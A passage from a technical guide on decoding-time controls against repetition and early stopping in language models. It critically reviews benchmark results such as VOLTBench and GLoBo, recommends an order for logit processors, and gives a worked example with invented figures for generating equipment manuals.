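Even so, beam search has stopped loops in at least one practical application. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used a language model, which the paper doesn't name, to explain the code of banking software. Under greedy decoding, it fell into three kinds of repetition:

- In lists of business rules, it repeated the same few conditions under new numbers.
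- In lists of the functions that a piece of code calls, it repeated one function name.
- In code for flowcharts, it repeated the closing command "endif".

A job that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160, because the loops ran to the length limit. Beam search with five partial texts solved the problem, but only with a setting called early stopping, which ends the search as soon as five complete texts exist.

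| Decoding | Runs | Runs with repetition | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 22 | 77% | 92 minutes |
| Beam search, early stopping off | 10 | 60% | 74 minutes |
| Beam search, early stopping on | 20 | 0% | 28 minutes |

Wang and colleagues explain that a longer search can lead back into repetition. The completion rule probably matters too. A text counts as complete only when it contains the stop token, and a loop doesn't produce one, so early stopping favours texts that end. The preference for short output helps here, but it is also a risk because a text that ends too soon still counts as complete. The reported success rate is the share of runs without repetition, so it doesn't show whether the explanations were complete.

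A presence penalty of 1.2 reduced the number of rule lists with repetition from 9 of 30 to none, and people rated their quality slightly higher. At 2.0, quality fell by 5%. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty failed on function lists and flowcharts but give no figures. A likely reason is that a presence penalty is bounded, while the probability the model assigns to the next "endif" keeps rising. Fine-tuning reduced repetition in all three kinds of text to between 0% and 2%, but it changes the model's weights.

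Beam search needed five times as much memory for the stored context, 62.5 gigabytes instead of 12.5. Its running time with five partial texts is less clear, since the paper reports 27.8 minutes in one comparison and 33.2 in another. The developers also found that one program initially wasn't passing the decoding settings to the program that ran the model, so checking which settings take effect is worthwhile.

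These outputs had a natural end, such as the last rule or the close of a flowchart, which open-ended text often lacks. Beam search still looped on some open-ended text in Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. Beam search with early stopping is therefore reasonable for structured output of predictable length, but this study provides little reason to use it for a novel.

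## Comparing and combining the interventions

Most studies of decoding-time control test one kind of method on their own choice of models and prompts, so their results are hard to compare. An exception is VOLTBench, which He and colleagues used to compare a repetition penalty, an entropy-based stopping rule, a length constraint and lookahead on the same model and task. The comparison is useful but omits details needed to interpret the numbers.

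### Four controls on one model

VOLTBench asks for texts of 5 to 500 sections and up to 100,000 words. The prose tasks are stories, diaries, dialogues and floor-by-floor descriptions of a building. The structured tasks are Python functions, mathematical formulas, and user or company profiles in JSON. The prompts come in English and Chinese and in simple and complex versions. Each prompt is supposed to run five times, because the benchmark tests reliability as well as quality. The main measures are:

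- Length variation is the standard deviation of the word count over repeated runs, divided by the mean.
- Length accuracy is 100% minus the relative gap between the mean length and the target. It ignores the spread, so runs of 10,000 and 30,000 words would score 100% on a target of 20,000.
- Story quality is a language model's rating of six qualities, such as coherence and clarity. The instructions tell the judge to ignore length.
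- Code accuracy is the share of the requested functions that are correct.

In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to write 100 sections of at least 200 words each, for a target of 20,000 words. Code accuracy comes from a separate prompt for 100 Python functions. The last row shows GLoBo, the method developed by He and colleagues.

| Method | Mean words | Length variation | Sections | Story quality | Code accuracy | Speed loss |
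|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 445 | 17.0% | 10 | 86.7% | 99.8% | – |
| Repetition penalty | 2,967 | 18.6% | 22 | 76.7% | 98% | Not given |
| Entropy stopping | 2,701 | 26.4% | 24 | 83.9% | 95% | 2.9% |
| Length constraint | 4,470 | 28.7% | 28 | 85.0% | 96% | Not given |
| Lookahead | 2,883 | 9.3% | 25 | 84.4% | 94% | 28.9% |
| GLoBo | 15,651 | 14.0% | 88 | 86.7% | 100% | 10.8% |

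None of the four standard controls reached a quarter of the target. The length constraint produced the most words but also had the highest variation. Lookahead had the lowest variation and slowed generation the most. The repetition penalty had the lowest story quality, about 7 to 8 points below the other three. However, its ratings had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so a handful of runs can't establish that difference.

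The code column shows that whether a model stops early depends on the task. The unmodified model scored 99.8%, writing nearly all of the 100 functions correctly, and the four controls lowered its score by 2 to 6 points. The paper's appendix dismisses the 99.8% as the accuracy of only ten sections, but that seems to be a misreading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0%, 1.5% and 0.6% when the prompt asked for 100, 200 and 500 functions, which is three functions each time, so the score is evidently a percentage of all the functions requested.

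Even among prose tasks, the prompt made more difference than any of the four controls. Asked for a 100-entry diary instead of a story, the same unmodified model averaged 6,999 words and 79 entries. A ranking based on the story prompt may therefore not hold for other long texts. Output that is too short is still a common problem. In tests of up to 32,000 words, Zhang and colleagues found that almost none of the 26 models in LIFEBench reached the maximum output length its developer advertised. Both benchmarks used models that are now old.

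### Missing settings

He and colleagues don't give the penalty's strength, the entropy threshold, the length bounds or the lookahead depth, so it is unclear what the four rows measured.

The clearest problem is that entropy stopping made the story six times as long, even though a stopping rule can only end a text sooner. Alyosify and colleagues proved this limit for their own entropy-based processor under greedy decoding. The program may have ignored the stop token and ended the text only when the uncertainty signal triggered a stop. In that case, blocking the stop token made the story longer, and the entropy threshold only limited the increase.

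Blocking the stop token might not explain the whole difference, however. Dividing words by sections gives 43 words per section for the unmodified model and 113 to 160 for the four controls. A rule that affects only the ending doesn't make the earlier sections longer, so either the last section ran very long or the runs also differed in their prompt, sampling settings or software.

He and colleagues also tested two of the controls on texts of 20,000 words without sections, and got quite different results:

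| Method | Novel: words | Variation | Building: words | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24,068 | 30.3% | 15,847 | 39.4% |
| Entropy stopping | 14,566 | 33.2% | 15,965 | 16.0% |
| Length constraint | 13,773 | 15.7% | 15,319 | 17.5% |
| GLoBo | 19,406 | 12.1% | 21,618 | 11.3% |

Entropy stopping shortened the novel by 39% and left the building description almost unchanged. The unmodified model wrote 54 times as many words for the novel as for the story with 100 chapters. The paper gives no repetition rate for these novels, so some of those words may have been repeated in loops.

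The lookahead row is ambiguous too. He and colleagues describe a method that improves the text by anticipating future probabilities, as foresight decoding does. The name "Lookahead Decoding" normally refers to a method that produces the same text faster, which couldn't have raised the length from 445 to 2,883 words. But the foresight methods whose computation has been published needed tens of times the usual amount, so a speed loss of 28.9% would imply a very shallow search.

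The outputs averaged 4,470 words, so the length constraint can't have been a minimum of 20,000, and a maximum wouldn't have lengthened them. The repetition penalty could at least plausibly have lengthened them, because a program that counts prompt tokens also penalises the stop token.

### How GLoBo reaches the target

GLoBo, short for "Stable Generation via Logits Boosting", controls the structure of the text directly. The program knows how many sections the user wants, what their headings look like and how long each should be. It makes three changes to the logits:

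1. It sets the stop token's logit to minus infinity until the last section.
2. It does the same for stock closing phrases such as "I hope these sections are helpful."
3. When a section has reached its target length, it waits for a full stop or a line break and then adds a large bonus to the next heading. If no pause comes within a grace period of, for example, 100 tokens, it adds the bonus anyway.

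Suppose the target is 270 tokens per section and the model is mid-sentence at token 270. If the sentence ends at token 291, the program boosts the next heading, and the new section starts cleanly. If the sentence is still running at token 370, the heading interrupts it.

The second change has to match the whole phrase to be usable. The paper's formula bans individual tokens, and banning every token in "I hope these" would also remove "I" from a diary.

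GLoBo's advantage in length is too large for the paper's other problems to explain. Human ratings also favor GLoBo. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each text, rated 100 outputs on a 10-point scale. GLoBo raised the unmodified model's ratings from 7.4 to 8.6 for fluency, from 7.0 to 8.2 for coherence and from 5.2 to 8.4 for adherence to the instructions.

The comparison with the other controls is less fair, because only GLoBo had the section plan built into its decoding. He et al. didn't test GLoBo's parts separately, so blocking the stop token might account for much of the gain. They also didn't compare GLoBo with a program that prompts the model for one section at a time, which would use the same plan without changing any logits.

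GLoBo also doesn't guarantee a complete text. It averaged 45 of 50 sections, 88 of 100, 147 of 200 and 327 of 500. The stop token stays blocked until the last section, so the incomplete outputs must have ended some other way, perhaps at a token limit, but the paper doesn't explain how.

The quality scores are surprising given Roush and colleagues' experiment, in which fiction deteriorated badly when the program blocked the stop token for 16,000 tokens. New headings may be part of the reason, since they give the model a fresh subject every few hundred words. They can't be the whole reason, because the version of GLoBo without headings scored 96.4% on the 20,000-word novel. The rating method may also explain the difference. Roush and colleagues had a judge rate separate passages, while He and colleagues' judge gave one set of scores for the whole text and could more easily have missed a decline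 towards the end.

### Figures that don't fit together

The paper's abstract says that GLoBo increases the base model's mean output length by 148% and reduces length volatility by 69%, and He and colleagues repeat both figures on the conference website. These figures actually match a comparison with LongWriter-8B, a different model that its developers trained for long texts:

| Compared with | Mean words | Increase with GLoBo | Length variation | Reduction with GLoBo |
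|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 148% | 45.4% | 69% |
| Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 3,417% | 17.0% | 18% |

The abstract therefore greatly understates the gain in length over the base model and overstates the gain in stability.

Several other numbers conflict:

- Length accuracy for unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on the 100-section task is 1.7% in the main results and 48.3% in the test of GLoBo on other models. The first figure matches the reported mean of 350 words. The second would require about 9,700 words, or more than 30,000. GLoBo's 77.2% is far better than the first figure but only moderately better than the second.
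- The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B averaged 10.33 sections, which is impossible with five runs because the average would have to be a multiple of 0.2. The mean and the standard deviation of 2.05 fit three runs with 8, 10 and 13 sections.
- A separate test with greedy decoding gives the same averages for 100 sections as the main test, 445 and 15,651 words. The main runs varied in length, so an exact match for both methods is unlikely. The greedy result for 50 sections doesn't have this problem.
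- In the 20-section test, GLoBo's length accuracy, section count and section spread are identical to LongWriter-8B's, although their mean lengths differ. GLoBo's 4,235 words should give an accuracy of 94.1% instead of 92.8%.

These look like errors in preparing the tables. They make the smaller differences between methods unreliable, but they don't overturn the main finding that GLoBo writes far more of the requested text.

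### Low variation can mean consistent failure

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest length variation in the 100-section test, at 1.9%, but every output fell far short of 100 sections. The variation was low because the model wrote two sections and about 176 words every time.

He and colleagues found the same pattern on HelloBench, another benchmark for long writing. Over ten runs with a target of 16,000 words, their base model averaged 913 words (standard deviation 174), while GLoBo averaged 16,158 (standard deviation 1,212). The base model's standard deviation was smaller only because it always stopped early.

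Variation is also hard to measure with few runs. If two methods have five runs each and their lengths are roughly normally distributed, one standard deviation must be about three times the other before chance is an unlikely explanation. In the main comparison, only the length constraint and lookahead differ by about that much in relative terms. GLoBo's 14.0% and the unmodified model's 17.0% are far too close to be evidence of a real difference.

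The success rate is the share of runs that contain every section, have an acceptable length and end properly. For most users, it is more informative than the variation. The shortest and longest outputs are also worth reporting, because an average can hide a single very bad run.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The best control depends on the failure, so the first step is to run the unmodified model several times and sort the outputs by how they went wrong. For each failure, the table lists a reasonable first control to try and that control's most likely side effect.

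| Failure | First remedy to try | Check for |
|---|---|---|
| Ends early or skips sections | Request one section at a time | Contradictions between sections |
| Repeats sentences in prose | DRY | Altered refrains, quotations and calculations |
| Loops in lists, tables or JSON | A multiplicative penalty of 1.05 to 1.1, or a count-based penalty | Invalid syntax and wrong values |
| Uses up its tokens before answering | A thinking budget with tokens reserved for the answer | Lower accuracy on hard problems |
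| Keeps reasoning after the answer has settled | Early exit after several consistent readings | Confident wrong answers |
| Writes more than the reader needs | An instruction to be brief | Missing parts of the answer |
| Keeps doubting a fact it doesn't know | Supply the fact in the prompt | Invented facts |

### The order of operations

Combined controls can interfere with each other because each one works on the output of the one before. A sensible order is:

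1. Measure entropy on the model's raw logits.
2. Apply the repetition penalties, but exempt the stop token.
3. Block or boost the stop token and any headings.
4. Apply top-k, top-p or min-p.
5. Apply the temperature and draw a token.

Entropy is computed first because later steps change it. For example, halving the temperature can lower it from 0.95 to 0.46 nats, so a rule that triggers above 0.55 nats would no longer do so. Truncation can reduce the entropy to zero.

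Penalties have to come before truncation, as they do in llama.cpp and in Chen and Wang's calculations. Suppose a loop token has a probability of 0.95 and a penalty subtracts 3 from only its logit. If the penalty comes first, the probability drops to about 0.49, and top-p 0.9 keeps some alternatives. If top-p comes first, it removes all the other tokens, and the penalty has no effect.

Adjustments to the stop token also need to come before truncation. If the stop token has a probability of 0.95, top-p 0.9 keeps only that token, and a minimum length applied afterwards would remove it too, leaving no token to choose. A bonus for the stop token has no effect if truncation has already removed it.

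Temperature can also be applied before truncation, as it is in Transformers, but changing the order means retuning the settings. Applying temperature before or after a multiplicative penalty gives the same result, because both only scale the logit, but the order matters for subtractive penalties. At a temperature of 0.5, a presence penalty of 1 applied before temperature has the same effect as a penalty of 2 applied after it.

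Changing the decoding method can also change the strength of a penalty. Hollows's comparison implies that the multiplicative penalty in Transformers is much weaker in beam search than in sampling, so someone who switches from sampling to beam search and keeps the penalty at 1.1 changes both the decoding method and the penalty's strength.

### Testing a setting

A useful first test is to run the new control at a setting that should have no effect, such as a multiplicative penalty of 1. Under greedy decoding, the output should exactly match the unmodified model's. Hollows began with this check, and any difference would have exposed a programming error. An extreme setting should visibly change the output. If it doesn't, the program may not be passing the setting on.

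After that, it makes sense to change one control at a time and keep the prompts, token limit and other settings the same. Controls also need to be tested together, whatever their separate results, because two that fail separately may work in combination.

Five runs are too few to show that a failure is rare. If none of the five fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20 clean runs, the upper limit is 14%, and with 60 it is 5%. The runs should cover several prompts, since the story and diary results show how much the prompt matters.

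Comparisons also need outputs of equal length. A method that shortens text should be compared with the truncation baseline, which cuts the original output to the same length. If a method lengthens text, cutting its output to the length of the original shows whether the part that the model could already write has become worse.

Repetition should never be the only measure. Weidmann and colleagues found that, on two large models, n-gram blocking reduced repetition slightly more than DRY did but lowered MT-Bench scores by nearly a full point out of 10. Counting items isn't enough either. In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, DRY increased the share of requested items that both models produced, but on 24 other tasks with known answers, it lowered the score for correct records from 31.3% to 18.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 24.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

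A decoding setting intended for general use should also pass tests of JSON validity, reasoning accuracy and exact copying, even if it was chosen to stop stories from repeating themselves. Someone also has to read a sample of the outputs, including some that passed every automatic test.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a local 8-billion-parameter model to write equipment manuals with 30 sections of about 200 words each. For each setting, it generates 20 outputs from several prompts, with a limit of 12,000 tokens per output. All the numbers in this example are invented.

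| Setting | Complete | Ended early | Looped to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Multiplicative penalty, 1.1 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Stop token blocked until section 30 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Both | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Most of the unmodified outputs end early, so the repetition penalty alone hardly helps. It prevents four loops, but most of those texts then end early. Blocking the stop token prevents the early endings but leaves many more texts in loops. Using both controls produces 16 complete manuals in 20 runs. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which is still clearly better than the unmodified model's.

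The company then cuts the complete manuals to the length of the unmodified ones, and reviewers rate the two sets about equally. The model also writes a parts list in JSON, and the penalty reduces the number of valid lists from 20 to 17. Because the list is a separate request, the company can switch the penalty off for that request.

The company then reads the manuals and finds a worse problem. In two of them, the penalty has caused the model to write "release valve" instead of "relief valve", a different part. The company replaces the multiplicative penalty with DRY and runs all the tests again. The part names are now correct, but DRY has caused the model to reword a safety warning that must appear identically in six sections. The solution is to have the model write a placeholder, which an ordinary program then replaces with the warning.

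Before adopting this set-up, the company should also try requesting one section at a time, with the outline and the earlier sections in the prompt. The model can then end each section normally, and if one section loops, the program can regenerate only that section.
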